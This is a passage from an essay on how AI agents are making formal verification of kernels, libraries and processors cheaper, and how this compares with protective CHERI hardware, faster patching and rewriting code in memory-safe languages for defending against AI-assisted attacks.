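In March 2026 AI still looked unlikely to change this soon. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that people had proved in three steps. Two leading reasoning models recognised its source but couldn't correctly apply one of the standard techniques the proof required.

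Six months later, two MIT researchers published a proof, written almost entirely by AI agents, that covers a whole kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching. At 6,657 lines of code, xv6 is comparable in size to seL4, but it was not designed to be verified. The theorem implies, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only that or one of a few listed error messages. This holds however the processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails.

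The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, they spent less than one working year between them.

People still did the hardest thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many were instructions to an agent to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, they chose an abstraction or rejected one that an agent had proposed. They didn't read the proofs, because a program called Rocq checks them. An agent can therefore make mistakes without producing a false theorem, provided that Rocq is sound and the theorem's statement matches what the researchers meant.

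The comparison with seL4's 25 person-years makes AI look somewhat better than it should. The seL4 team had to design its kernel and invent many of its methods, while the MIT researchers are experts who could build on later tools. The xv6 theorem also doesn't show that one program can't leak information to another, as a proof for seL4 does. In other respects the xv6 proof goes further, covering several cores, the boot code, and a disk that writes to memory by itself.

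Quick proof repairs may matter as much as the low initial cost, because software changes constantly and a proof that takes months to repair soon applies only to an old version. Any change to xv6's source alters the compiled program and breaks many proofs. The agents needed a median of 35 minutes and two prompts to fix all of them after an update, though the worst case took 12 hours.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the approach to software that people depend on. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, explains the method. Claude turned each existing fuzzing test into a theorem that no input of up to 64 megabytes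 causes a failure, and then proved the theorem. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

These proofs cover RISC-V machine code, so they don't apply to phones or laptops with other kinds of processor. They presumably also don't cover parts of a library that the original tests never used. Even so, they compete directly with protective hardware, because a vendor that can prove a library never overruns its memory can deliver the result as an ordinary update to machines people already own.

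### AI-written proofs about processors

Processors suit this kind of work because the ISA already defines correct behavior. The obstacle has been that engineers had to find the helper facts by hand, like the rule in the earlier example that the counter is always even.

*CIll* (2026) describes how ChatGPT-5.2 read the source of three small open RISC-V cores and suggested helper facts to rIC3, the model checker that lowRISC uses for Ibex. The checker tests every suggestion, so a bad one wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. *CircuitProver* (2026) describes AI-written proofs that each hold for a whole family of circuits, such as one design at every possible width.

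Lee and Kang (2026) went much further in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, verifying a kind of processor that had seemed out of reach. They proved that a design with any number of out-of-order cores behaves as a RISC-V specification requires, for every program, however long it runs. Arm's proofs of its own out-of-order cores are only bounded.

Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof. Lee and Kang designed the processor and the main specifications, and had to approve any change to them. One agent found that an intermediate specification allowed behaviour it shouldn't, and proposed the right fix. In another case, an agent handled a type of memory instruction wrongly until the researchers suggested a different approach. Lee and Kang don't report what the work cost.

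The processor is simpler than one in a laptop. It runs instructions out of order but lacks register renaming and can't start several instructions at once, which commercial designs do for speed. The proof treats memory as an abstract component, so it leaves out caches. Lee and Kang also designed their processor to make the proof manageable, which a company with an existing chip can't do. The design doesn't include CHERI. Still, the result makes a full proof of a fast protective processor look achievable in a few years, when it recently looked like an open-ended research problem.

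The rest of a chip project hasn't sped up as much. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one person directing AI agents took a small RISC-V chip from an empty folder to a design ready for manufacture in five weeks. On 10 August 2026, Hickey submitted the design to a service that combines many small designs in one production run, and later revised it. The chip is expected on 12 May 2027, nine months after the first submission, so the wait is about eight times as long as design and proof took.

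Much of Hickey's chip isn't proved either. Of the 902 cells that store the first version's data, only 288, or 31.9%, came from designs that a proof checker had verified. Agents wrote the rest as ordinary RTL. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods, so the example doesn't show what a typical engineer could do.

Model checkers turn many of their questions into versions of a logic puzzle called SAT. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI had found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of the puzzle, that takes less than exponential time. The result is theoretical. None of the proof projects above used it, and there is no sign yet that it has changed verification tools. If, for illustration, such an algorithm took 2<sup>n/log n</sup> steps for a puzzle with n variables, using logarithms to base 2, a puzzle with 1,024 variables would still take about 2<sup>102</sup>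 steps, far too many for any computer. Existing SAT solvers can often solve much larger puzzles that come from real circuits, because those puzzles have a structure the solvers can exploit.

### A sum for coverage

A simple calculation shows how much replacement limits the benefit. The inputs are illustrative and don't forecast anything.

Suppose that equipment lasts 10 years, so owners replace a tenth of it each year, and that half of new units have protective processors. After three years, owners have replaced 30% of their machines, and 15% of all machines are protected. If the hardware blocks 67% of attack paths on a protected machine, it has closed about 10% of the paths across all machines (0.15 × 0.67).

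| Change to the starting case | Machines protected | Share of paths the hardware blocks | Paths closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 67% | 10% |
| Equipment lasts 20 years | 7.5% | 67% | 5% |
| Equipment lasts 4 years | 37.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Every new unit is protected | 30% | 67% | 20% |
| No protection against use after free | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| Ten years pass instead of three | 50% | 67% | 34% |
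| Equipment lasts 4 years and every new unit is protected | 75% | 67% | 50% |

The 67% is generous because it counts only Microsoft's memory-safety bugs. As a share of all its vulnerabilities, the figure would be nearer 47%, which reduces the starting case to 7%. Attacks that use stolen passwords or deception reduce it further. The three years begin only when protected machines are on sale in volume, and nobody yet sells a laptop or server with CHERI.

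Attackers won't target machines evenly, either. If a company has protected three of its 20 machines, an intruder who needs access to only one machine will try the other 17. But the company can put its three protected machines where a break-in would do the most harm, such as at the edge of its network or in front of its encryption keys. That could protect the company much more than 15% coverage suggests.

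In the starting case, the closed share grows by about three percentage points a year, while the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles at least twice a year by recent estimates. The two measures have different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. But an attack path that the hardware actually closes stays closed however good the models become.

### When more effort helps the defender

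Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 article *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* formally models this kind of race. It shows that in some contests, extra investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. One of its examples is the search for software vulnerabilities.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 20 exploitable bugs, an attacker and a defender search for them with equal skill, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. If each side independently finds half of the bugs, the attacker will have, on average, five that the defender missed. This average is 20 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share that each side finds.

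| Share of bugs each side finds | Bugs only the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

Better AI therefore helps the attacker at first. Once both sides can find nearly every vulnerability, the defender wins, because the attacker has almost none left to exploit.

The defender may do even better than this if both sides tend to find the same bugs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay urging charities to pay for proofs of critical software, relays a third-hand anecdote about people who sell vulnerabilities. When one group finds a new flaw, a dozen others running the same models reportedly find it within a day or two. If this is true, a software maker running those models should find the flaw too.

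This all assumes that fixes reach the machines. If a manufacturer finds and fixes half of the 20 bugs and then stops sending updates, while attackers later learn to find 90% of the rest, the attackers will have nine. A processor that blocks two thirds of those would leave them three. Protective hardware is most valuable on machines that seldom get updates, but these are often the last machines that owners replace.

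Even timely patching may help less than the table suggests, because programmers keep adding bugs. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue that defenders keep clearing. In its example, AI that makes both sides four times faster leaves the expected size of the attack surface unchanged but raises successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only attackers have AI, exploits rise to 13.23. These numbers depend on the chosen inputs, but it is plausible that faster patching can keep the number of open vulnerabilities steady while attackers exploit each one sooner. Preventing a whole class of bugs shortens the queue.

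### Faster patching

In *AI has compressed the attack timeline*, written for the CHERI Alliance, Mike Eftimakis argues that AI now turns a published flaw into an exploit faster than people can install the fix. Eftimakis concludes that patching still matters but "can no longer be the primary control", and that systems should limit the damage from unfixed bugs.

The diagnosis is sound, but new chips may not be the quickest remedy. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists reasons why some industries patch slowly, including rules on updating medical devices, compatibility with other companies' equipment, and operators who can't tolerate downtime. A hospital that struggles to approve a software update will find it harder to approve a new device. The argument for hardware is that the hospital has to approve the device only once, and is then protected even against bugs nobody has discovered.

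AI may also speed up the slow parts of patching, such as writing fixes, testing them and checking that nothing else breaks. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, so faster patching is the better investment for most organisations this year. Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson of New York University think neither guardrails on AI models nor automated patching is enough alone. According to NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, they recommend building software with memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification, all of which run on existing machines.

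### Rewriting the software instead

The strongest rival to CHERI may be AI that translates old C and C++ code into a safe language such as Rust. Alex Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, compared the two in *Memory Safety at Scale* (2026), a talk to a CHERI conference. Rebert tentatively suggested that the move to safe software might be complete in 2060, or in 2035 if AI makes software work 10 to 100 times faster.

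Writing new code in a safe language, even while leaving old code as it is, already reduces the total number of vulnerabilities faster than one might expect, because old code tends to have fewer left as people gradually find and fix them. Compilers can also add bounds checks to existing C++ code without slowing it much. But old code may be less safe than this pattern suggests, because the pattern comes from a period when people did the searching, and AI models are now finding flaws that had survived for years.

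Rebert sketched two futures. In one, AI progress levels off and nobody can rewrite the enormous amount of existing open-source C and C++. CHERI would then be valuable because it can enforce bounds in code that Google doesn't own and can't change. Temporal safety would still be the difficulty, since Rebert considers the current hardware prototypes too slow for mass use.

In the other future, AI carries out what Rebert calls "The Great Rewrite", and CHERI still has work to do in three places:

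- Just-in-time compilers, such as the one that runs JavaScript in Chrome, generate machine code as they go, so writing the compiler itself in a safe language doesn't make its output safe.
- Operating systems and firmware have to control hardware in ways that a language can't check.
- Some C and C++ will survive, and safe code will have to call it, so compartments would help contain any errors.

Events so far favour the second future. AI progress hasn't levelled off, and Anthropic's proofs suggest another way to deal with C libraries, which is to leave them in C and prove them memory-safe instead of rewriting them. Rewriting carries some risk, because the new version must preserve undocumented behaviour that other programs rely on.

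Even if every new server had a protective processor from 2030, which is optimistic, owners would not finish replacing their servers until between 2034 and 2036, given service lives of four to six years. Rebert's faster rewrite might end at about the same time. CHERI would matter most on servers only if it arrived soon or the rewrite went more slowly than its supporters hope.

Fil-C, a compiler that makes C programs memory-safe without new hardware, is also available as a stopgap. It provides the temporal safety that ordinary bounds checks lack, but measurements that Rebert quotes suggest that programs take between one and four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. Someone running a small, important service might accept that today, but a company with thousands of servers probably wouldn't, and would benefit from CHERI's much smaller overhead.

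### How far can proof go?

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, is among the most optimistic about defence. He argued in *flexHEG* that in software, when both sides are as capable as possible, "the defender just wins". He pointed to DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible, and expects AI to make the proofs much cheaper. He is less sure that designers can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks, a caution consistent with the attacks on confidential computing described earlier.

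HACMS's own Red Team reported vulnerabilities at the end, which makes that example weaker than he suggests. In the limit he describes, the defender wins only on the properties that someone thought to prove. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs but argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing the specification.

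In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official Sail model of RISC-V that let one core bring back a memory mapping another core had just deleted. A processor that matched the model perfectly could have had the same flaw. When they tested their own model of the whole machine against an emulator and two real processor designs, they found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but they had also wrongly modeled the disk as always handling requests in order.

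Engineers can catch some bad specifications automatically. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately alter a circuit and see whether the AI-written properties still hold. A property that holds for the broken circuit isn't checking much. The test can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

Proof checkers also need attention, because soundness bugs in them can let a false proof pass. The essay on funding formal methods describes how its author used a frontier model to look for flaws in five popular verification tools and confirmed soundness bugs in four, including Rocq. An attacker who supplied a library along with its proof might exploit such a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since had an agent port their work to Lean, a separate proof checker, which makes it much less likely that a bug in Rocq affected their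 result.

Supporters of proof disagree about what to spend money on. The essay recommends sending experts to harden the systems that people already depend on, and training many more of them worldwide. It warns against paying for AI to write verified replacements for popular programs, because much of what those programs must do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports. In a reply, Adam Chlipala, a researcher in formal verification, says he would rather regenerate all code regularly than harden "rickety conventional code bases". He thinks engineers will eventually replace whole systems whose overall purpose is easy to state, so the requirements of each old part will matter less. He may be right in the long run, but a water company needs to protect its existing plant before anyone redesigns it.

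Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for making important systems open and verifiable at every layer, from applications down to chips, partly because people otherwise have to trust the companies and governments that control their devices. That argument holds even if attackers improve before new hardware arrives. A voting machine or a device that protects private keys is worth making verifiable even if most other computers never are, and such devices can often run acceptably on the slower chips that outsiders can inspect.
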